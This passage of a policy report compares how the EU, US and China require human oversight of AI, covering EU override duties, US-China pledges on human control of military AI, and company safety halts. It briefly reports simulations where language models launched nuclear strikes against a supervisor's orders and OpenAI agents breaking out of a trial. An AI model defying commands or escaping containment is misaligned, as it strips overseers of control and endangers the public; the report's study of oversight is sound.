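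The European Union has set the most explicit duties. Under its AI Act of 2024, people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants, must be able to override its output and stop it with a button or something similar. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate these models, order changes to them or have them withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to judge, and most of the companies they could affect are not European.

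Russia offers little basis for comparison because it has no developer close to the leading American or Chinese companies, so its rulers have not had to choose between a very capable system and a controllable one. Its main AI companies signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021.

### Human control as a diplomatic phrase

Leaders have found it much easier to agree on human control than to make rules for it. When President Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden conceded nothing new, since the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. It was a new public commitment for Xi, though it fitted China's centralised control of its warheads. The statement bound neither government and included no way to verify compliance.

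Talks about AI itself went more slowly. American and Chinese officials had met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, so Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) uses "first" narrowly, for a conversation within the trade negotiations of September 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word. Washington called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

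Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he wanted the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

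Bessent gives two versions of the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would let a machine choose targets once a person had approved the operation. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

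It would be hard to check even if they had. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. No instrument can yet show whether an AI system will stay within its orders. Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Models may behave differently in a real command post, but the simulations show why a promise of human involvement depends on whether the system does what the human decides.

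### The countries compared

| Measure | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties to monitor, override or stop | No federal duty; California requires published frameworks and incident reports | Duty to stop illegal content; monitoring and exit duties for human-like AI; new rules on agents | Duty to allow override and stopping, postponed to 2027 and 2028; testing duties for the most capable models |
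| Published safety frameworks | Companies write and revise their own | Advisory national framework; companies' voluntary commitments | Required of developers of the most capable models |
| Outside testing | METR, Redwood Research and the British institute, partly by the companies' choice | Mostly universities and state-affiliated laboratories | European Commission may evaluate models since August 2026 |
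| Money and staff | OpenAI: about 20 percent extra computing for monitored models; Anthropic: about 150 engineers moved | No comparable figures | No comparable figures |
| Halts for safety | OpenAI and Anthropic, July to October 2026 | None known | None known |

The American column covers what companies have done more than what the government has done. The US government requires the least of its developers, and the European Union, on paper, requires the most. China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mainly in ways that would not stop a disobedient system.

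### Regime type, technical lead or company choice

AI rules in the European Union and the United States differ at least as much as those in the United States and China. Both the European Union and the United States have elected governments, so something other than elections must explain the difference between them. Regime type better explains the content of Chinese rules, since a party that cannot lose an election has an interest in what chatbots tell the public. It does not explain why Chinese law has been slower to deal with systems that act on their own.

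Technical lead probably explains most of the difference in halts. OpenAI applies its strictest monitoring only to models at or above a certain capability, and only one family of its models has reached the Critical threshold. A developer with weaker systems has had no comparable reason to stop. Bessent said China is "probably many years behind" in advanced chips. He was defending export controls, but Chinese leaders themselves worry about falling further behind. A government that thinks it is losing the race has a strong incentive to hurry, as Horowitz and colleagues' argument about insecure arsenals implies.

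A lead gives companies a reason to stop but can't force them to. OpenAI and Anthropic own their systems and halted work under a president who opposes restrictions, so the decision was theirs. They also had commercial reasons, since their customers will not want agents that attack other companies and a voluntary pause may help prevent a compulsory one.

Democracy did play an indirect part. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, METR could publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and California could pass a law that the president would not have chosen. This pressure resembles the congressional pressure that led to coded locks on nuclear weapons in Europe. Fewer people are free to apply such pressure in an autocracy, but an autocracy can act faster once its leaders are convinced, as companies found in July 2026 when they had to change their chatbots.

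So far the record weakly contradicts the prediction that autocracies will give up more speed and capability than democracies to keep AI controllable. The evidence is weak because, as far as anyone outside China knows, no Chinese developer has yet had to choose between a powerful system and the ability to contain it. The first clear test will come when a Chinese company's agents break out of a trial, as OpenAI's did, and the Chinese government finds out. The government could order a halt without asking a legislature or a court, and outsiders might learn of it only from a delayed release.
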